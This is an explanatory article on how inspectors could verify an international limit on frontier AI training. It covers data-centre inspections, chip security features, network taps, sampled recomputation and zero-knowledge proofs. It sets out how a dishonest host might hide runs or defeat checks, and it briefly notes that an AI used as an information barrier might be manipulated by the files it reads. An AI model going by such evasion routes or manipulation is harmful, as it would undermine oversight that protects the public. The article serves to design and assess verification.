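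The May 2026 summit in Beijing between the US and Chinese presidents led, among other things, to official talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as vulnerable to concerns over access and verification. On 24 November, twelve researchers, several of them Chinese, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with both governments and industry.

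A natural next step would be for a government to stage trial inspections with a willing AI company, much as Britain staged them at its own military sites. Preferably, some of the staff would try to hide a training run. Without such cheating, which the UK–Norway exercises left out, a trial would show little about how inspections would work with a dishonest host.

### Five days in a data centre

If a state requested a challenge inspection of a suspected data centre under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, the host would get 12 hours' notice and then up to 108 hours before inspectors entered.

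Managed access should work well for checking whether a building contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart treat 5,000 chips as a small-to-medium amount. At 2025 prices, 5,000 H100s would cost about $156 million. They need racks, power and cooling, and the host would have to remove them past people recording every vehicle. If the host covered the racks and hid the cables connecting them, inspectors could still count the racks, as they counted covered warheads under New START. Checking a declared stock is also quick. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site were missing, checking 60 random positions would find at least one gap about 95 per cent of the time.

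The same procedure largely fails to show what the chips have been doing. Those 5,000 chips could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours, so a host could start one after hearing of the inspection and finish it before the team came in. It could also stop a run and switch the chips to customer service within minutes. Nerve agent leaves residues that a laboratory can find years later, but a chip's working memory holds only its current job. A training run leaves mostly logs and saved copies of the model, and the host keeps both. The host could send the weights out over the network, or someone could carry them out of the building, since the treaty does not let inspectors search people.

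Managed access also depends on the host being able to clear up a suspicion by other means. A host can lift one end of the sheet over a radar to show inspectors what is underneath, but a computation has no equivalent. A list of running programs shows only the names the host has given them, and the full code and data would expose the training method. A host could show a small random part of the work, but inspectors would need technical checks that researchers are still developing to confirm that the part was genuine.

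A permanent team of inspectors would do better than visiting ones because it could watch the chips arrive, keep cameras on them and ask about an unfamiliar job while it was still running. The IAEA's regular monitoring of civilian nuclear material is a closer precedent for this than challenge inspections are. Challenge inspections would then have the narrower task of finding undeclared chips.

### The case against the nuclear analogy

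Proposals for AI treaties often borrow from nuclear arms control, but there are good reasons to doubt the comparison. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable, whereas Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with the same computation become more capable as methods and data improve. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore allow steadily more powerful models. For that reason they would also restrict research, but limits on research are much harder to verify than limits on missiles.

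Unlike warheads, which have only one use, the chips that could train a forbidden model spend much of their time on lawful work. In this respect data centres resemble the vaccine plants that troubled the negotiators of the biological weapons protocol.

Time is also a problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force 13 years after Bush presented the American draft, and the Trilateral Initiative spent six years on a measurement it never used. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An AI agreement that took as long to negotiate would come many model generations too late.

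Defenders of the analogy can argue that chips could serve the purpose that missiles served in the strategic treaties, as the large, countable thing that the smaller secret depends on. Chips are expensive, frontier AI needs thousands of them, and few factories can make them. Martin and Kelly (2026) write in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. According to the Oxford report, checks on data centres are workable if engineers first build the necessary equipment, but detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would face severe political obstacles.

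The defenders are right that inspectors could start finding and counting chips with existing methods, but the sceptics are right that verifying what the chips compute is still an unsolved problem. An agreement reached before anyone solves that problem would have to be crude. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors could verify a shutdown fairly easily, because a building that draws no power is not training anything. A shutdown would also cut off every customer, so a company that wanted to keep serving them during a pause would need a way to show what its chips were doing.

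## Information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs for AI workloads

Workload verification means checking what computation a set of AI chips has performed. The host must show that its chips did only permitted work, without handing over the weights, code or data. Most of the proposed methods have close counterparts in warhead verification.

### Thresholds, templates and barriers

Checking a cap on training computation works like an attribute test. The inspector checks only whether a run used more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations, much as inspectors under the Trilateral Initiative were to check only whether a container held more than a set mass of plutonium. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models that may pose a systemic risk, and an American executive order, revoked in 2025, used 10²⁶. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training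 is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that both relied on companies to report their own figures.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At full speed they would need 116 days. An inspector who knows only the number of chips can therefore rule out a run of that size within any three-month period. But at 40 per cent, the same chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence, in about three days. To verify a limit that low, the inspector has to know what the chips were doing.

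Recomputation, which works like a template test, can help verify AI workloads. The host declares that certain code, data and starting weights produced a certain result, and the inspector reruns part of the work and compares. Warhead inspectors had trouble finding a reference item they could trust, but here the inspector's own rerun is the reference. Because the rerun needs the host's secrets, it has to take place behind an information barrier, in this case a processor that both sides trust and that releases only a verdict.

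The host must also be unable to change its records after learning which ones the inspector will check. It can commit to them with hashes, as in the proposed Warhead Passport, because a hash changes completely if anyone alters a single digit in the file. The host hashes every record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash represents the whole set. It gives that hash to the inspector. Later it can reveal one record out of a million, along with about 20 intermediate hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the record belonged to the original set.

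If 1 per cent of the declared work is false and the inspector checks 300 records at random, the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record, whether there are a hundred thousand records or a billion. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would be 1 per cent of the 10²⁶ that the site could perform in 290 days, so 300 checks would probably expose a host that had declared it as something else. A run of 10²² operations, the size at which the draft treaty starts to require approval, would be 0.01 per cent, and catching it with the same probability would take about 30,000 checks.

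These figures hold only if a check always recognises a false record. If checks missed half of the false records they examined, 300 checks would catch the host only about 78 per cent of the time.

### Security features in the chips

The most direct approach uses functions that manufacturers build into the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how it could work:

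1. A feature called secure boot allows the chip to run only system software that the two sides have approved.
2. That software records which code, data and weights the chip used for each job.
3. The chip signs the record with a secret key that the host cannot read, so the inspector can detect a forgery.
4. A confidential program compares the signed records with the host's declaration and reports whether they match.

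A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology nonprofit.

No other method shows so precisely what a chip did. The host has to certify that the approved software and the signed records leak nothing else. The inspector has a harder job, since it must authenticate the chip, which a company in the host's country may have designed or made. Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

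Engineers usually cannot repair flaws in a chip's hardware after manufacture, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working unless someone regularly confirmed that they were complying. This would also apply to chips in hidden data centres. But whoever gave the confirmation could switch off another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

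### Devices on the cables and power lines

Separate monitoring devices remove the need to rely on a chip's reports about its own activity. A network tap copies a random sample of the data sent between servers, and other sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Trusted computers then calculate what data the declared jobs should have sent and how much power they should have used. A large undeclared job would show up as traffic that no declared job explains, or as chips that use more power or finish declared work more slowly than expected.

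If the analysis stays confidential, the inspector learns only whether the readings fit the declaration. But the tap handles some of the host's most valuable data, and a hidden transmitter in it could be used for spying. To certify the tap, the host would want a simple, published design, scans of every unit, the right to take some units apart and a guarantee that none connects to the internet. To authenticate it, the inspector would want tamper-evident casings and proof that no cable bypasses the taps. Choosing units at random would help both sides, as it would with warhead instruments.

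Taps between servers miss the data that chips exchange inside a server. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping those links would require redesigning proprietary hardware, and the inspector could not read encrypted traffic without the key. Full coverage could also take one device per chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less exact. If the sensors left 5 per cent of the work in the example above unexplained, the gap would be 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the draft treaty's limit. Baker and colleagues therefore consider such devices best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

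*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps collect evidence, the host commits to it, and computers in a room with no outside connections then examine a random sample. The design would use zero-knowledge proofs only if they matured enough to be the better choice.

### Rerunning the work in a shared cluster

Baker and colleagues call the computers that run these checks a trusted cluster. The inspector chooses some of the committed records, and the host brings the corresponding code, data and saved weights to the cluster. The cluster reruns the work, and only a short verdict leaves the room that houses it.

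The inspector supplies and operates the machines, so it can authenticate them at home. The host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, checks what people carry out and limits how much information leaves. With this division, neither side needs to be the last to inspect the equipment in private, whereas both wanted to be with the UK–Norway information barrier. The arrangement still depends on the host's guards, but a company already relies on guards to protect its own data centres.

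The rerun may need the same type of chip as the original work, and the inspector may not trust that chip. The host could convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware. The inspector could also imitate the host's chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that the overhead is about 10,000-fold, so this would suit only tiny samples.

### Honest runs that disagree

Identical work on two chips can give slightly different answers. Chips store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the chip does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Thousands of parallel calculations finish in varying order, so a model's final weights vary too. The parties therefore have to agree on a tolerance for comparing results, as they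 would when comparing two warheads of the same type.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how large the tolerance has to be. They designed their method for customers who pay another company to adapt a model. The company saves its progress at intervals, for example every 2,000 training steps, and commits to the saved copies. A committee then reruns a random sample of intervals and compares the gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust each weight. To set the tolerances, the researchers compared honest runs on ten types of chip and, for most tests, tripled the largest differences they found.

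The test caught every case in which the researchers skipped some of the data, reused old gradients, lowered numerical precision or altered the inputs. The researchers also tried an attacker who knew the limits and stayed just inside them. This attacker changed none of the targeted predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model, compared with 86 per cent when there were no limits. An older test that measured only the overall distance between two sets of weights missed every such attack at intervals of 2,000 steps.

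The test rarely rejected honest intervals. The highest rate was 1.1 per cent, when the researchers set the limits on one dataset and applied them to another. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would have about a 24 per cent chance of wrongly failing an honest host. The parties would therefore need a rule for repeating a failed check.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, treat the tolerance for small discrepancies as a weakness, because a dishonest host can hide many small changes that each fall within it. Their system is meant to verify that a company protects people's data by adding the random noise it promised. An enclave, which is a protected area of an ordinary processor, keeps the model and the noise and rechecks a sample of the work that untrusted AI chips do. It also keeps a running total of the small discrepancies it finds. This added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent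 overhead to training language models, whereas training entirely inside the enclave was 8 to 9.2 times slower.

The alternative to allowing a tolerance is to make the chips produce identical outputs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model of 7 billion parameters on eight chips. But one common way of splitting a model across chips would lose 64 to 89 per cent of its communication speed unless engineers wrote special software for it.

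### What the 2026 experiments cost

Two other systems from 2026 also check samples of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way for a customer to audit a company that adapts a secret model for them. The company divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps, and commits to the values at the edges of each block. The customer later picks blocks at random, and an enclave on the company's premises recomputes them and reports only whether they match. Because the weights never leave the enclave, it is effectively an information barrier.

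*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents a signed log of an entire training run. For each step, the log contains a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. A checking program on the trainer's computer replays 1 per cent of the steps at random. Anyone with the log can check whether the trainer used a particular piece of data, but does not learn the training technique. When the researchers tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, they could not do so without damaging its normal performance. Replay alone would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching a trainer who falsified 300 steps, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching one who falsified a single step.

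| System | Models tested | Share rechecked | Added cost | What the checking party has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Four models, including one with 4 billion parameters, of which they trained 24.9 million | 5% of intervals | 14.3% more computing, for a modelled run of a million steps | Most members of a five-member committee |
| Jin and colleagues | Several, including language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters | Blocks the customer chooses | 18–36% more training time for the smaller language model, 11–28% for the larger | An enclave in the company's processor |
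| Liu and Sharma | 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters | 1% of steps | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A disguised program on the trainer's computer |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the figure from Su and colleagues includes the audit, while the training times from Jin and colleagues cover only record-keeping. Checking one block of the 14-billion-parameter model took another 30 to 122 seconds. The records took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need about 87 terabytes.

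These results are good evidence that checking a sample adds modest overhead, at least for models far smaller than the largest ones. They are much weaker evidence that the methods would work against a government. Su and colleagues rely on the company losing a deposit if it cheats, and in their example about $493 is enough to deter cheating. Their committee also sees the training data. Liu and Sharma wanted to make research papers easier to trust, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or extract their disguised program. Jin and colleagues do not address attacks on the enclave. A state with its own chip engineers might be able to defeat the disguised program or the enclave.

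### Serving customers without training

During a pause, the inspector could check that no training is under way instead of examining every job. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes using a property that serving customers naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks, which the title suggests is compartmentalization. A data centre can answer each customer separately, but the chips in a large training run have to keep combining their results. An inspector could then check that the work stays in separate compartments without learning what is in them.

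*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests another approach, which is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that new saved copies of a model would be erased before the host could finish uploading them to the servers that run it. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Uploading it at 1 gigabyte a second would take 13.5 minutes, so a wipe every five minutes would interrupt the upload.

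The inspector can check a wipe by sending enough random data to fill the memory. Random data can't be compressed, so the host has to overwrite everything else to store it. The inspector then sends a new random number and asks for a hash of the data and that number together. A correct and prompt answer shows that the data were all there. The inspector could have calculated the answer itself, so it learns nothing about the model. This makes the check similar to a zero-knowledge protocol.

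The host would have to certify that the device delivering the random data does not read or alter anything else. The inspector would have to authenticate the amount of memory, since a wipe proves little if a chip has more than the host declared or if another computer stores the data for it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats memory checks as an optional addition to taps. One guess, in the post on slowing AI training, is that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around such limits, unless AI speeds up the research.

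The inspector might also want to know that the host is serving customers with an approved model and not a newer, secret one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a quick test for this. A neural network calculates its answer layer by layer, each value depending on values in the layer before, and the host commits to all of them. The inspector picks one value in the final answer and checks that it follows from the approved weights and the values it depends on. The inspector then picks one of those earlier values and repeats the check, continuing back to the customer's question.

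For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the host needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to an answer, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds on the same computer. The faster method's proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes. The researchers could distinguish the original model from a version adapted for conversation, and their attempts to forge the intermediate values failed in all of about 3.5 million checks. But their formal security argument covers only a host that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour, and a cleverer forgery might still succeed.

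Each check shows the inspector some of the weights, so the test is not zero-knowledge. Several thousand checks could expose a large part of a 14-gigabyte model. The host could prevent this by having the trusted cluster perform the checks and release only the verdicts.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the host prove that it had produced a committed model with a declared procedure, without revealing the weights or data. The inspector would check the proof on its own computer, so it could confirm the mathematics without authenticating the chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey, distinguishes proofs of a model's answers, proofs of every training step, and audits that prove only some property of the training.

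Proving every training step still takes far too much computation for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network, so a million steps would take more than 28 years. Researchers have proved training steps for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only when the training changed a small add-on and left the rest of the model fixed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that even then each step took about 250 seconds. They also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. If the same chips had to produce the proof, a 100-day run would take about 137,000 years.

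Existing proofs generally do not hide the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the proof or the program that checks it essentially contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. This is a serious drawback for a host, since the training procedure is harder to protect than the weights.

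Liang and colleagues make the proof affordable by leaving out the training steps. Their method proves how well the finished model performs:

1. The inspector chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text.
2. The host commits to its weights.
3. The inspector chooses the test passages, too late for the host to prepare the model for them.
4. The host proves what score the committed model achieves on them.

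For a model with 13 billion parameters, the prototype took 131 seconds to prove the parts of the calculation it covers, and the inspector could check the result in less than half a second. The proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted. The inspector learns the score and the architecture but not the weights.

This method could suit a limit on pretraining loss, but its proof covers only the model the host submits. Under such a limit, the host would want a poor score, so it could submit a weak model and keep a better one. The score also does not show how much computation the training used, so the method cannot enforce a cap on operations.

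Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would hide the model's architecture while checking the training itself. The host would commit to a private description of the procedure, the data and the starting weights. During training it would commit to intermediate results, while taps recorded hashes of the traffic between servers. The inspector would then choose random steps, and the host would prove that its declared procedure produced both the committed results and the recorded traffic. Each step's proof would also update a running count of operations and show that the total was still below the agreed cap. The inspector would still learn roughly how large the model was and how many layers it had.

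The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype would take about three years. The paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of a training step, which calculates the gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. Nobody had demonstrated such a proof when the paper was written, and the researchers acknowledge that failure to produce one would mean redesigning the whole protocol. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

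Zero-knowledge verification of AI workloads depends on physical equipment as well as mathematics. Without taps to tie the proofs to the real computation, a host could prove things about an invented one, so the inspector would have to authenticate the taps and the host would have to certify them. Cryptography therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the equipment that the two sides must trust.

### What carries over from warheads

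Digital evidence is easier to handle than physical objects in several ways. The host can commit to a file exactly, while two warheads of the same type always differ a little. Inspectors can repeat a failed check on the same data without moving the item or adjusting a detector. Sandia's panel thought it unlikely that an inspection would include more than a few tens of measurements per warhead, but a computer can make thousands of checks in one inspection. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the inspector would check 4,605 numbers chosen at random from a calculation. If 1 per cent of all the numbers in the calculation were wrong, the chance of missing every error would be about one in 10²⁰.

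Trusting the equipment is harder for AI workloads, because an H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors. The old, simple processors that Princeton's researchers proposed would be far too slow to rerun modern training. They might still be able to compare hashes or control what leaves a trusted cluster, which would let the two sides focus their inspection on a few small parts.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using an AI system as the information barrier. It could read the host's code and records and release only its answer to the inspector's question. They estimate this could be feasible in one to four years. Such a system could judge what research was for, which a fixed program would struggle to do. But both sides would have to trust a model whose reasoning neither can fully inspect, and they would need to know that nothing in the host's files could manipulate it.

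*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions, inspectors could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods. They expect that a determined host could get around the chip-based and external verification devices until research makes substantial progress.

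Most of these methods cannot find a hidden data centre, just as a warhead test cannot find a hidden bomb. To close this gap, Baker and colleagues propose random checks of chips' location and ownership, from manufacture to destruction. Chips sold before such a system began would be the hardest to trace, and a host could already have enough of them for a forbidden run.
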